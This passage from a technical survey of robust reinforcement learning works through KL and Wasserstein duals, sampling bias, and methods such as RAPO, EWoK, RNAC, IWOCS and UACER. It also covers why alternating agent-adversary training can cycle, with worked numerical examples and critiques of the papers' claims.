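No kernel within the limit can give a value below $g(\eta)$, whatever $\eta$ is. The highest of these lower bounds is exact:

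$$\min_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)\le\rho}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')v(s')=\sup_{\eta>0}\,g(\eta).$$

The slope of $g$ is $\big(\rho-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\eta\|p)\big)/\eta^2$, so $g$ rises while the tilted distribution's divergence from $p$ is below $\rho$, peaks where the divergence equals $\rho$, and falls beyond that. Finding the worst case therefore requires finding one number, $\eta$, for each state and action. The formula needs only an average under the nominal kernel, which an ordinary simulator can supply.

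### One wrong number, two kinds of error

One can either put $\eta$ into $g$ or build an adversary that tilts the nominal probabilities by $\eta$. The table shows both for the three-state example, where the next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 and the radius is 0.0645.

| $\eta$ | Dual value $g(\eta)$ | Value under the tilted kernel | KL divergence of the tilted kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.24 | 7.25 | 0.014 |
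| 0.1 | 6.58 | 6.58 | 0.0645 |
| 0.2 | 6.20 | 4.99 | 0.31 |

At 0.05, the adversary is too weak to find the worst case and gives 7.25, which is too high, while the dual value of 6.24 is too low. At 0.2, the adversary breaks its limit, but the dual value is still a valid lower bound. Restricting the functions $\eta(s,a)$ that a program may use therefore biases the worst-case estimate towards pessimism, while restricting the adversary biases it towards optimism.

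Over a whole episode, a calculation that uses $g$ at every step also gives a value no higher than the policy's robust value, provided the averages and next-state values are exact. If a learned critic overestimates the next-state values, the supposed lower bound can exceed the true worst case.

If the tilted kernel is within the limit, the true worst case lies between the two calculated values, which are 6.24 and 7.25 in the first row. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, recommend monitoring the gap between these values, which equals $\big(\rho-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\eta\|p)\big)/\eta$.

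Wasserstein sets have a similar dual, in which the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ for each unit of transport:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\min_{x}\big[v(x)+\lambda\,c(s',x)\big]-\lambda\rho .$$

In the earlier example with a transport budget of 0.1, setting the dual variable to 6 gives the exact value of 7.2. Setting it to 5 gives 7.0 and setting it to 10 gives 6.8, so a wrong setting again gives a pessimistic value.

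### Why small samples push the estimate up

In a large problem, a program can't sum over all next states, so it draws $m$ of them from the nominal kernel and replaces the sum in $g$ with an average over these samples. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the sample average is too low in expectation. The logarithm has a minus sign in front, so the estimate of $g$ is biased upward.

With two draws and $\eta=0.1$, the estimate in the three-state example averages 6.91 instead of 6.58. With 16 draws, it averages about 6.63. Refitting $\eta$ to each sample increases the bias because the program then maximises over noise, and with two draws this raises the average to 7.27. The lower bound is therefore reliable only when the average under the nominal kernel is accurate, and a dual method with few samples can overestimate the worst-case value as much as a weak adversary does.

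Kim and Sreenath suggest subtracting a safety margin of about $\sqrt{\log(1/\xi)/m}\,/\,\eta$, where $\xi$ is the accepted chance of error. For $m=16$ draws, $\xi=0.05$ and $\eta=0.1$, the margin is 4.3, far more than the average bias of 0.05. Drawing more samples or estimating the error by resampling the data, which they also mention, seems more useful here.

A tempting shortcut is to skip the dual and take the lowest of the $m$ sampled values. This amounts to an adversary that puts all its probability on one of $m$ equally likely outcomes, which has a KL divergence of

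$$1\cdot\log\frac{1}{1/m}=\log m$$

from the sample. With 16 draws that is 2.77, or 43 times the radius in the example. The plain minimum therefore breaks the limit unless the radius is at least $\log m$, and drawing more samples makes the violation worse. Kim and Sreenath add that the divergence is infinite in a continuous space. That is true of a kernel that always leads to one fixed state. If the program draws a fresh sample on every visit, the lowest draw varies, and the kernel that results has a divergence of $\log m-(m-1)/m$ when no two next states have the same value. For 16 draws this is 1.84, which is still far outside the limit.

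### A network that predicts the dual variable

Kim and Sreenath's Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization (RAPO) applies the KL dual to simulated robots. Tilting can't change a deterministic simulator, so RAPO runs several simulators with different masses, friction coefficients and motor strengths. The same torque then leads to several next states, which together serve as a random nominal kernel.

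In each round, the agent collects experience in the standard simulator. For every state and action it visited, the program draws $m$ next states from the ensemble, and the critic estimates their values. A network predicts $\eta$ from the state and, optionally, the action. A bisection search then adjusts the prediction to fit the KL limit, and the critic learns from the target $r+\gamma\,g(\eta)$. The agent learns with PPO.

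RAPO also changes how often it draws from each simulator. If $h_k$ is the average value of the next states that simulator $k$ produces, and $w^0_k$ its original weight, the new weight is

$$w_k\ \propto\ w^0_k\,e^{-\beta h_k},$$

with $\beta$ set by a separate KL limit on the weights. Suppose three simulated pendulums of 1, 2 and 3 kg start with equal weights and have average values of 10, 8 and 5. With $\beta=0.2$, their weights become 0.19, 0.29 and 0.52.

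RAPO's dual can only reweight the outcomes of its simulators, because the simulators supply the nominal kernel and a KL set allows no new next states. If no simulator has a 3 kg pendulum, RAPO can't find the harm that one would do. This weakens Kim and Sreenath's argument that the dual avoids the blind spots of methods that test a finite list of models, which can miss a worst case that lies between the models. Adding simulators helps, and Kim and Sreenath prove that, for models drawn at random from a range of parameters, the error from using $K$ of them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$.

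The network's training loss is harder to square with the theory. It is the average target plus a penalty for exceeding the KL limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,g(\eta)\big]+c\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\eta\|p)-\rho\big)^2\Big].$$

Training lowers this loss, but the right $\eta$ maximises $g$. If the predicted $\eta$ is too small, lowering $g$ pushes $\eta$ further towards zero, where $g$ falls without limit. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the tilted distribution is well within the KL limit there.

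A version of the algorithm in the paper's appendix leaves out the term $-\rho/\eta$. The remaining expression falls steadily as $\eta$ grows, so training raises $\eta$ until the penalty stops it near the limit, as it should for an adversary. But the target is then too high, at 7.23 instead of 6.58 in the three-state example. Subtracting $\rho/\eta$ after finding $\eta$ would correct it. In both versions, the bisection search sets the $\eta$ used in the target, which limits the damage from a badly trained network but also means that the network saves little of the searching it was meant to replace.

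A small error in $\eta$ matters little, because $g$ is flat at its peak. If $\eta^\star$ is the best value, $R$ the difference between the highest and lowest next-state values, and $\eta_{\min}$ the smallest prediction allowed, Kim and Sreenath's bound is

$$g(\eta^\star)-g(\eta)\ \le\ \frac{R^2}{8\,\eta_{\min}}\,(\eta-\eta^\star)^2 .$$

Halving the error in $\eta$ thus cuts the bound to a quarter of its size. In the example, predicting 0.11 instead of 0.1 lowers the result by 0.007. Over a long episode the loss can grow by a factor of up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 for $\gamma=0.99$, which would turn 0.007 into about 0.7.

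The bound covers only the error in the dual variable. Kim and Sreenath also bound how far the states visited under RAPO's substitute kernel differ from those visited under the true worst-case kernel. That bound contains the square roots of both KL radii, which more sampling or training can't reduce, so it doesn't establish that RAPO approaches the true worst case.

### RAPO on simulated robots

On a simulated two-legged walker, Kim and Sreenath scaled the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, with five training runs for each setting. RAPO's return was close to PPO's within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2 and higher than every rival method's outside it. Increasing the number of simulators from 4 to 32 raised the normalised return on the walker from 0.65 to 0.75. On the four-legged Ant, the return rose from 0.50 with 4 simulators to 0.62 with 16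 and then levelled off.

Removing the network or the reweighting made the agents less robust. Without the network, the program searched for $\eta$ directly for a limited number of steps, and Kim and Sreenath attribute the weaker result to stopping the search early. Running the search to completion would have better tested whether the network is needed.

In a harder task, a simulated quadrotor had to move a load on a flexible cable along a set path. The training loads weighed up to 0.25 kg, on cables of up to 0.5 m. The shifted test used a 0.5 kg load on a 1 m cable, with random forces and torques up to twice as large. A flight counted as a crash if the quadrotor touched the ground, tilted by more than 60 degrees or strayed more than a metre from its path.

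| Method | Crashes in the shifted test | Error in the shifted test (cm) | Error in training conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst of the sampled simulators | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors cover only flights that didn't crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better. RAPO's real advantage is therefore probably larger than the gap between its 9.4 cm error and the others' 15.2 and 18.2 cm. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they used 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 aren't whole numbers. Even with no crashes in 20 flights, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also used a single heavy load on a long cable, so it measures performance under one severe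 shift, not in the worst case.

### Dual functions with guarantees

Most of the theory of dual functions concerns how many samples they need. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) replace the separate search at each state-action pair with one fitting problem. They choose the function from a dual class $\mathcal G$, such as neural networks of a certain size, that maximises the average dual value over the collected data. If the class contained every function, the result would be the exact worst case at almost every pair in the data.

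Their formula covers a family of divergences that includes KL, and it uses two numbers per pair, $\eta$ and $\nu$. For KL it amounts to

$$\nu-\frac{\rho}{\eta}-\frac1\eta\sum_{s'}p(s')\,e^{\eta(\nu-v(s'))-1}.$$

Maximising over $\nu$ recovers $g(\eta)$, and any other choice of $\nu$ again gives a lower bound. Introducing $\nu$ removes the logarithm around the average, so a single observed next state per state-action pair gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed choice of the two functions. This suits an agent that can't return to a state and sample again. Fitting the functions to a small dataset still biases the result upward.

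The main assumption limits the error from restricting the dual functions to $\mathcal G$. For every value function in the critic's class and every policy, the best function in $\mathcal G$ must have an average dual value within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}}$ of the best possible. For example, at a radius of 0.0645, the usual three-state action has a worst-case value of 6.58, attained at $\eta=0.1$. The earlier pair with nominal probabilities 0, 0.9 and 0.1 for the same next states has a worst-case value of 4.66, attained at $\eta\approx0.158$. If the dual class contains only constants and the agent visits both pairs equally often, the best constant is about 0.12. It gives 6.56 and 4.63, so $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}}$ is about 0.03.

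With $n$ observations and finite function classes, the average error in the estimated worst case is then at most of the order

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathcal F$ is the critic's class, and $B$ bounds the size of the terms being averaged. More data reduces only the square root. Ghosh and colleagues note that wide or deep networks can approximate any dual function, but as with neural adversaries, this doesn't ensure that training finds the right weights. They also assume that $\mathcal F$ is closed under the robust Bellman equation, meaning that a robust update of any function in the class gives another function in the class.

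An average error can be small even when the error is large at a state-action pair that the agent rarely visits. This matters because the agent collects its data under the nominal kernel, while the worst-case kernel may lead it to quite different states. Ghosh and colleagues therefore exclude kernels that reach states the nominal kernel never reaches. KL sets already exclude these kernels, but total variation sets need an additional assumption to do so.

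Their bound on the agent's total loss over $K$ episodes grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$ and adds $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}}$ only once. This looks too favourable if the dual class stays too small. Suppose the class contains only the constant 0.05, and the agent can choose between the three-state action and a safe action worth 6.4. The dual value of the three-state action is 6.24, so the agent settles on the safe action and loses 0.18 in every episode, and its total loss should grow in proportion to $K$. This problem does not arise in the sample-size results, where they set $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dual}}$ to zero.

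*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to several agents with different goals, each with its own uncertainty set. It makes the same assumption about the dual class, and its bound again includes a dual error. In a game with total variation uncertainty, the method performed much better than its non-robust counterpart when the transitions shifted, and it was competitive with an exact robust calculation. The theory covers data requirements but not computing time. The algorithm evaluates every combination of the agents' deterministic policies, and even one agent with ten states, two actions and five time steps has $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{15}$.

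### Resampling next states

The tilting formula can also generate bad transitions for the agent to experience. EWoK, the method introduced in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, draws $N$ next states from the simulator after each action and continues from one of them, chosen with probability

$$\frac{e^{-v(s_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-v(s_j)/\lambda}} .$$

The temperature $\lambda$ is $1/\eta$. The agent stores the chosen transition and learns from it as it would from any other, so EWoK works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. An EWoK agent also trains in the bad states it would reach under the harmful kernel, whereas RAPO's agent visits only states that the standard simulator leads to.

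Sampling error makes the result optimistic here too. A single draw leaves the transition dynamics unperturbed. In the three-state example with $\lambda=10$, the average value of the chosen next state is 7.33 with two draws and about 6.8 with ten, compared with 6.58 under exact tilting.

EWoK also uses a single temperature for every state and action, which in effect penalises each unit of divergence at a fixed rate instead of setting a fixed limit. For the pair with probabilities 0, 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 10 gives 4.99, although the worst case within the radius is 4.66. The tilted distribution has a KL divergence of only 0.022, about a third of the limit. The strength of the attack also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling all rewards has the same effect on the adversary as halving the temperature.

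A theorem in the EWoK paper shows that the method converges when calculations are exact and each state-action pair has its own temperature. The method starts from the nominal kernel, computes the policy's values, tilts the nominal kernel by those values, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest possible error in the values by at most $\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.99$, cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial size can take about 460 rounds.

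On a small grid with a cliff, the nominal optimal policy walked along the edge, while the policy learned with EWoK kept away from it, much like the exact robust policy. The researchers also tested EWoK on a cart balancing a pole and on simulated walkers, adding random noise to the state or action so that there were different next states to choose from. When the noise at test time differed from the training noise, the same algorithms lost less reward with EWoK than without it. On the running walker, however, EWoK lowered the reward under the training noise.

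### Uncertainty sets designed for sampling

In *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) choose uncertainty sets for ease of computation rather than to model the uncertainty. They point out that a KL set needs a dual variable for each state and action, and that a contamination set needs the lowest value among all states, which can't be found by search in a large problem. Their method, RNAC, uses sets for which a few samples from the nominal kernel give an unbiased estimate of the worst case.

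For the double-sampling set, the simulator draws $m$ next states and the adversary shifts the probabilities of choosing among them, within a limit around equal probabilities. The uncertainty set is defined as all the kernels that the adversary can produce in this way. The sampled worst case is too high for a KL set, but for the double-sampling set it is right on average by definition. With two draws, the target is

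$$r+\gamma\Big(\tfrac12\big(v(s_1)+v(s_2)\big)-\delta\,\big|v(s_1)-v(s_2)\big|\Big).$$

The experiments use $\delta=\tfrac16$, so the adversary picks the worse of the two draws two thirds of the time. In the three-state example, the probabilities become 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13, and the value is 7.3. No next state can become more than a third more likely than under the nominal kernel. There is no restriction gap relative to this set, but an engineer who believes that a rare failure could be twice as likely needs a larger set.

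The other set uses an integral probability metric, which measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference between their averages of any function in a chosen family. Zhou and colleagues choose functions built from the critic's own features. If the critic is linear, $v(s)=w^\top\psi(s)$, with a constant as its first feature, the worst case is

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')-\delta\,\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert ,$$

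where $w_{2:d}$ is the weight vector without the constant's weight. Like Kumar and colleagues' norm balls, this set allows negative probabilities, though they don't arise if $\delta$ is small and every state has a positive nominal probability.

The penalty is the same for every state and action. So if the critic can represent the values exactly and the task never ends, subtracting the penalty lowers all values equally and leaves the best policy unchanged, and the formula can't explain a gain in robustness. For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues penalise almost all of the critic's weights, and they suspect this kind of regularisation helps the network train.

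RNAC still did well in tests. On three simulated robots, with 30 training runs each, its reward fell more slowly than PPO's as joints became stiffer or motors weaker. In a navigation task for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the test added a constant bias to the steering, with noise between 1 and 1.5 on a scale from −2 to 2. RNAC agents trained with the double-sampling set reached the target every time. Agents trained with random action noise reached it in 67.5% of runs, those trained with random dynamics in 9%, and PPO agents never. With the other set and training without noise, RNAC also reached the target every time, compared with 13%, 2% and 0% for the other three methods, in the same order. A theory in which the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't explain that last result.

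### Regularisers as implicit adversaries

RNAC's formulas subtract a penalty from the ordinary value, and the KL dual does something similar. For a fixed $\eta$ and no hard limit, the adversary pays $1/\eta$ per unit of KL divergence, and the outcome is

$$-\frac1\eta\log\sum_{s'}p(s')\,e^{-\eta v(s')}\ \approx\ \text{mean}-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\text{variance}.$$

Penalising the variance of the next state's value during training therefore prepares an agent for a transition adversary without building one. A penalty can replace such an adversary only if it distinguishes risky actions from safe ones. The table shows how five penalties affect the choice between the three-state action, which has a nominal value of 7.8, and an action with a certain value of 7.

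| Regulariser | What it penalises | Can it make the safe action preferable? |
|---|---|---|
| KL price | Spread of the next state's value | Yes, above $\eta\approx0.13$ |
| Double sampling | Average difference between two draws | Yes, above $\delta\approx0.27$ |
| Norm ball with the same radius everywhere | Spread of the values of all states | No |
| RNAC's norm of a linear critic's weights | Size of the critic's weights | No |
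| Policy entropy | Unequal action probabilities | No |

Entropy regularisation is the most widely used of these. It adds a reward for choosing actions more randomly, and it does correspond to an adversary, but one that changes rewards. For a policy $\pi$ in a single state with equally likely actions as the reference,

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_a\pi(a)\,\big[r(a)-\Delta(a)\big],$$

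where the adversary may choose any changes $\Delta$ for which the average of $e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}$ over the actions is at most 1. With two actions, $\alpha=1$ and a policy that takes one of them 90% of the time, the adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.59 and raises the other's by 1.61.

This penalty doesn't depend on where an action may lead. In the example, the entropy-regularised agent takes the risky action $e^{0.8/\alpha}$ times as often as the safe one. A larger $\alpha$ brings the ratio closer to 1 but never below it. With a KL radius of 0.0645, the risky action is worth 6.58 in the worst case, so the robust policy always takes the safe action, which is worth 7. The entropy-regularised agent can't exceed 6.79, the average of the two values. Therefore neither entropy regularisation alone nor any other penalty that depends only on the policy can solve kernel-robust problems in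 general, because two tasks can have identical nominal values and very different worst cases.

Eysenbach and Levine's proof that entropy regularisation solves some robust problems doesn't conflict with this. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the method maximises a lower bound on a robust objective, and the policy with the best lower bound need not have the best worst-case performance. In their tests on the hopper, the entropy-regularised algorithm SAC coped with changes in gravity about as well as RNAC. When they stiffened the leg joint instead, SAC's reward fell faster than RNAC's.

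## Training the agent and the adversary against each other

Dual formulas exist only for uncertainty sets with a convenient form. An adversary that pushes on a robot's foot or sets the robot's mass usually has to learn by trial and error, and the most harmful choice changes as the agent improves. Most methods therefore train the agent and the adversary together.

### The alternating loop

Let $\pi_k$ be the agent's policy and $\nu_k$ the adversary after $k$ rounds of training. Each round has two phases:

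1. The program freezes the agent and updates the adversary $n_\nu$ times to lower $R(\pi_k,P_\nu)$, which gives $\nu_{k+1}$.
2. It then freezes the adversary and updates the agent $n_\pi$ times to raise $R(\pi,P_{\nu_{k+1}})$, which gives $\pi_{k+1}$.

In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) run 200 such rounds on simulated robots. If $n_\nu$ is too small, the adversary falls behind, and the agent's return rises only because its opponent is weak. If $n_\pi$ is too large, the agent learns to beat one particular opponent. Xie and colleagues' four-to-one ratio favours the adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues instead update all networks after the same batch of episodes, so each side responds to an opponent that is already changing.

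Algorithms that learn from stored experience have a further difficulty, because some of that experience comes from earlier rounds with a different adversary. In UACER, the agent's critic takes the state and the agent's action as input but not the adversary's push, so it learns from those old transitions as if they came from the present environment.

### Why best replies can go in circles

Vinitsky and colleagues' example of a robot in a north or south wind can be treated as a simple game. Suppose the robot must lean one way before it knows the wind's direction, and earns 1 if it leans into the wind and 0 if it falls.

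| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 1 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 1 |

If the robot leans north, the adversary's best reply is a south wind. The robot's best reply to that is to lean south, and the adversary then switches to a north wind. The robot leans north again and the cycle repeats, so training never settles even though each side always chooses its best reply. The measured return is 1 after each of the robot's training phases and 0 after each of the adversary's, so a training curve can show either value depending on when the return is measured.

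No fixed lean guarantees the robot more than 0. If it chooses its lean by tossing a coin, it earns 0.5 on average in either wind. It cannot average more than that against an adversary that chooses the wind by tossing a coin. The solution is therefore a pair of mixed strategies, meaning that both sides choose at random.

Small steps don't remove the problem. If the robot leans north with probability $p$ and the wind blows from the north with probability $q$, the expected return is

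$$\tfrac12+2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big).$$

When both sides take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1+4\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.05$, the distance doubles in about 140 steps. When they take turns, they circle the solution without getting closer.

The robot could also have a third option, a slow and careful walk that earns 0.7 in either wind. This is the most robust choice, but the robot never chooses it when the two sides alternate best replies. It can earn 1 against any single wind by leaning, so it always leans, and the cycle continues.

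### How accurate the adversary has to be

Wang, Ho and Petrik designed a version of the loop with an explicit accuracy requirement, called double-loop robust policy gradient. Before policy update $t$, an inner loop must find a kernel $P_t$ that satisfies

$$R(\pi_t,P_t)\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi_t,P)+\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon_{t+1}\le\gamma\,\epsilon_t .$$

The outer loop then takes one gradient step on the policy against $P_t$. If the adversary can produce every kernel in the set, $\epsilon_t$ bounds its optimisation gap. The bound is loose at first, so early updates need little computation, and it tightens later because errors in the inner loop can make the policy cycle.

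This schedule can require a great deal of computation. When the inner loop also uses gradient steps, it needs a number of them proportional to $1/\epsilon_t^2$. For $\gamma=0.99$, each policy update then needs about 2% more inner steps than the one before, so after 1,000 updates the number has grown by a factor of more than 500 million. With a rectangular set, the robust Bellman recursion needs far less computation because one extra pass per policy update is enough.

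The schedule is probably stricter than necessary. In the standard analysis of such algorithms, the bound depends only on the average of the errors, so a constant tolerance with the same average should work as well. For 10,000 updates and $\gamma=0.99$, that constant would be about 1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Neural-network methods usually give the adversary a fixed number of updates instead and don't measure how far it is from the worst case in each round.

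Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed that their algorithm finds the best robust policy for any compact uncertainty set, as long as the inner loop is accurate enough. They tested it on random problems of three sizes, with 50 examples of each, and its error relative to an exact robust calculation fell to zero. However, all of these problems had rectangular uncertainty sets.

### When an exact adversary is not enough

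That promise rested on a property called subgradient dominance. Let $J(\pi)$ be the worst-case cost of a policy and $\pi^\star$ the best policy. The property holds if there is a constant $D$ such that, for every policy,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^\star)\ \le\ D\,G(\pi),$$

where $G(\pi)$ measures how much the slope of the worst-case cost still allows the policy to improve. If the property holds, a policy that no small change can improve must be the best one. In April 2026, Kitamura and colleagues proved that it can fail with only two kernels.

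The proof uses the three-state task described earlier, in which gradient descent with small steps stays near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although another policy has a cost of only 0.1. States 1 and 2 are ordinary, and the third state is costly. Under one kernel, the first action always leads to state 1, while the second leads from state 1 to the costly state but is harmless in state 2. The other kernel swaps the roles of states 1 and 2. The lower-cost policy always takes the first action, so it never enters the costly state unless it starts there. The higher-cost policy always takes the second action and has the same cost under either kernel.

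Suppose an agent with the bad policy tries the first action in state 1 with probability 0.001. Under the kernel that makes state 1 dangerous, its cost falls by about 0.00004, because it reaches the costly state slightly later. Under the other kernel, its cost rises by about 0.007, because it leaves a safe state for a dangerous one. The worst-case cost is the higher of the two, so the change raises it. Trying the first action in both states is no better. At a probability of one half, the worst-case cost is about 1.94. An agent that changes its policy gradually has to pass through policies with a higher worst-case cost before it reaches the good one.

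A cleverer algorithm can't avoid the difficulty in general. Kitamura and colleagues' NP-hardness result for finite lists of kernels applies to any permitted error in the worst-case cost

$$\epsilon<\frac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)} .$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, this covers errors of up to 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that a list of logical conditions holds. The problem is also hard when the kernels form an sa-rectangular set but the cost function comes from a finite list. So in robust constrained problems, where a policy has to keep several costs below their limits, even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits can be NP-hard.

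Either of two conditions restores the guarantee, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state. The first is that each policy has only one worst-case kernel. The second is that, among a policy's worst-case kernels, one gives the highest cost for every state and action at once. Either condition prevents the conflict in the counterexample, where an improvement under one worst-case kernel was harmful under the other. The resulting bound on the number of policy updates is still enormous because it contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

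For a convex coupled set, a designer can make the worst-case kernel unique by penalizing the adversary for departures from the nominal kernel, using a large enough penalty $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2$. But this penalty may keep the adversary very close to the nominal kernel. With three states and $\gamma=0.9$, the general smoothness bound of Wang, Ho and Petrik gives $\tau\approx16{,}200$. A change of size 0.035 in the kernel would then incur a penalty of 10, which is the most the adversary could ever gain.

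The refutation affects the global convergence claims for general sets in four works: the 2023 paper by Wang, Ho and Petrik, its successor by Wang, Xu and colleagues, the 2023 paper by Li, Kuhn and Sutter, and an earlier paper by Kitamura and others on robust constrained problems. The successor had claimed faster convergence, with the number of policy updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^4$.

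Kitamura and colleagues also found the mistakes in two of the proofs. The 2023 proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik gives a non-negative quantity an upper bound that is never positive, which is possible only if the policy is already optimal. The mistake in Kitamura's earlier proof is confusing a minimum over several gradients with a minimum over their mixtures. For example, suppose $y$ is chosen to minimise the maximum of $xy$ over $x$ between −1 and 1. The result is 1 if $y$ must be −1 or 1, but 0 if $y$ can also be 0, which is an equal mixture of the two.

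For s-rectangular sets, Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that the property does hold. Some of these sets have it without meeting either condition.

### Several adversaries at once

To end the cycle, Vinitsky and colleagues proposed in 2020 to draw one of several adversaries at random for each episode. Each adversary learns only from its own episodes. In the wind game, a robot that faces a north-wind adversary and a south-wind adversary equally often earns 0.5 on average by leaning and 0.7 by walking carefully, so it learns to walk carefully. Neither adversary can then gain by changing its wind, so the cycle ends.

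Training against several adversaries helps only if they differ. If two adversaries both start with a north wind, the robot learns to lean north, then both switch to a south wind, and the cycle continues as it would with a single adversary. The training objective doesn't reward variety, since every adversary is trained to find the most harmful reply to the same agent. Vinitsky and colleagues relied on random starting weights and noisy gradients to keep the adversaries different.

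The table shows the mean return in the eight held-out tests, which set the friction of different body parts to high or low values. The adversaries added a disturbance of at most 0.25 to each of the agent's actions, which ranged from −1 to 1.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
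| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population of adversaries helped a lot on the hopper, somewhat on the half-cheetah and hardly at all on the ant. With the total number of training steps fixed, the hopper's return rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then generally declined as it grew to eleven, the largest number tested. Vinitsky and colleagues had expected that adding adversaries would stop helping at some point, but they didn't establish why it did.

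Domain randomisation did best on two robots, but on the half-cheetah it did worse than training without an adversary. The half-cheetah agent had focused on the lowest friction values and performed worse at the others. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

### Adding one bad kernel at a time

Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), the method of Zouitine and colleagues that builds a list of bad kernels, avoids the game. It trains an agent for each kernel $P_j$ on the list and stores its value estimate $Q^\star_{P_j}(s,a)$. The combined policy takes the action with the highest

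$$Q_i(s,a)=\min_{j\le i}\,Q^\star_{P_j}(s,a).$$

The algorithm then searches for the kernel that is worst for the combined policy. If this kernel lowers the return below the estimate, the algorithm adds it to the list and repeats the process.

IWOCS solves the wind game in two rounds. Once the list contains both winds, the minimum value is 0 for leaning either way and 0.7 for the careful walk. In longer tasks the estimate is too optimistic, because each $Q^\star_{P_j}$ is calculated as if the agent will act with knowledge of the kernel from the next step on. On a small grid where wind could blow the agent backwards, IWOCS reached the exact robust value after two iterations.

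For simulated robots, Zouitine and colleagues trained each agent with SAC. Value networks are unreliable in states they weren't trained on, so a second network predicts the next state under each kernel, and IWOCS ignores a kernel's value estimate wherever this prediction is poor. If no estimate is left, IWOCS uses a policy trained with domain randomisation.

The IWOCS experiments compared two ways of finding the worst kernel. Grid search tries evenly spaced parameter values, which is practical only for a few parameters. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, tests a batch of random parameter vectors, moves towards the most harmful ones and repeats. The tests covered 11 tasks with two or three unknown parameters and ten random seeds. All methods had the same total of 4 or 5 million training steps, which IWOCS divided among its agents. On a scale where ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, IWOCS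 had an average worst-case score of 2.04 ± 0.11 with grid search and 1.88 ± 0.26 with CMA-ES, while domain randomisation scored 0.70 ± 0.08.

Much of this lead comes from two hopper tasks, where grid search scored 6.52 and 4.94. Without them, the averages are 1.22 for grid search and 1.08 for CMA-ES. On the two Ant tasks, both versions did much worse than M2TD3. IWOCS also used SAC while M2TD3 used TD3, so part of the difference may come from the learning algorithm. Grid search scored higher than CMA-ES on nine tasks, which suggests that CMA-ES sometimes missed the worst kernel. But the final test also used a grid, which favours agents trained on grid points.

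IWOCS can also stop too early. In four of ten runs on a humanoid stand-up task, the search returned the kernel already on the list, and training ended. The retrained policy's return on this kernel was between 138,000 and 158,000, but the search recorded it as 56,700, the same as before retraining. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A noisy evaluation or a switch to the fallback policy could have caused it, and in either case, finding the same kernel again would not be a good reason to stop.

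### Steadier critics and gentler adversaries

UACER keeps the alternating loop and tries to make its value estimates less erratic. The agent and the adversary each have several critics, which start from different weights and use different activation functions. In round $n$ of $N$, the value estimate is

$$\text{mean}+\beta(n)\cdot\text{standard deviation},\qquad \beta(n)=\beta_0\,e^{-\lambda n/N}+\beta_{\min},$$

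taken over the critics. The weight $\beta$ starts near 1, so early training favours actions about which the critics disagree, and then falls towards zero.

The paper includes a theorem stating that this estimate converges to the true value. The theorem assumes that each critic is right on average, which is doubtful when the opponent keeps changing. The proof also treats the error of the mean as zero. If five independent critics each have an error with a standard deviation of 10, the error of their mean still has a standard deviation of about 4.5, however long training lasts. The support for UACER therefore comes from its experiments.

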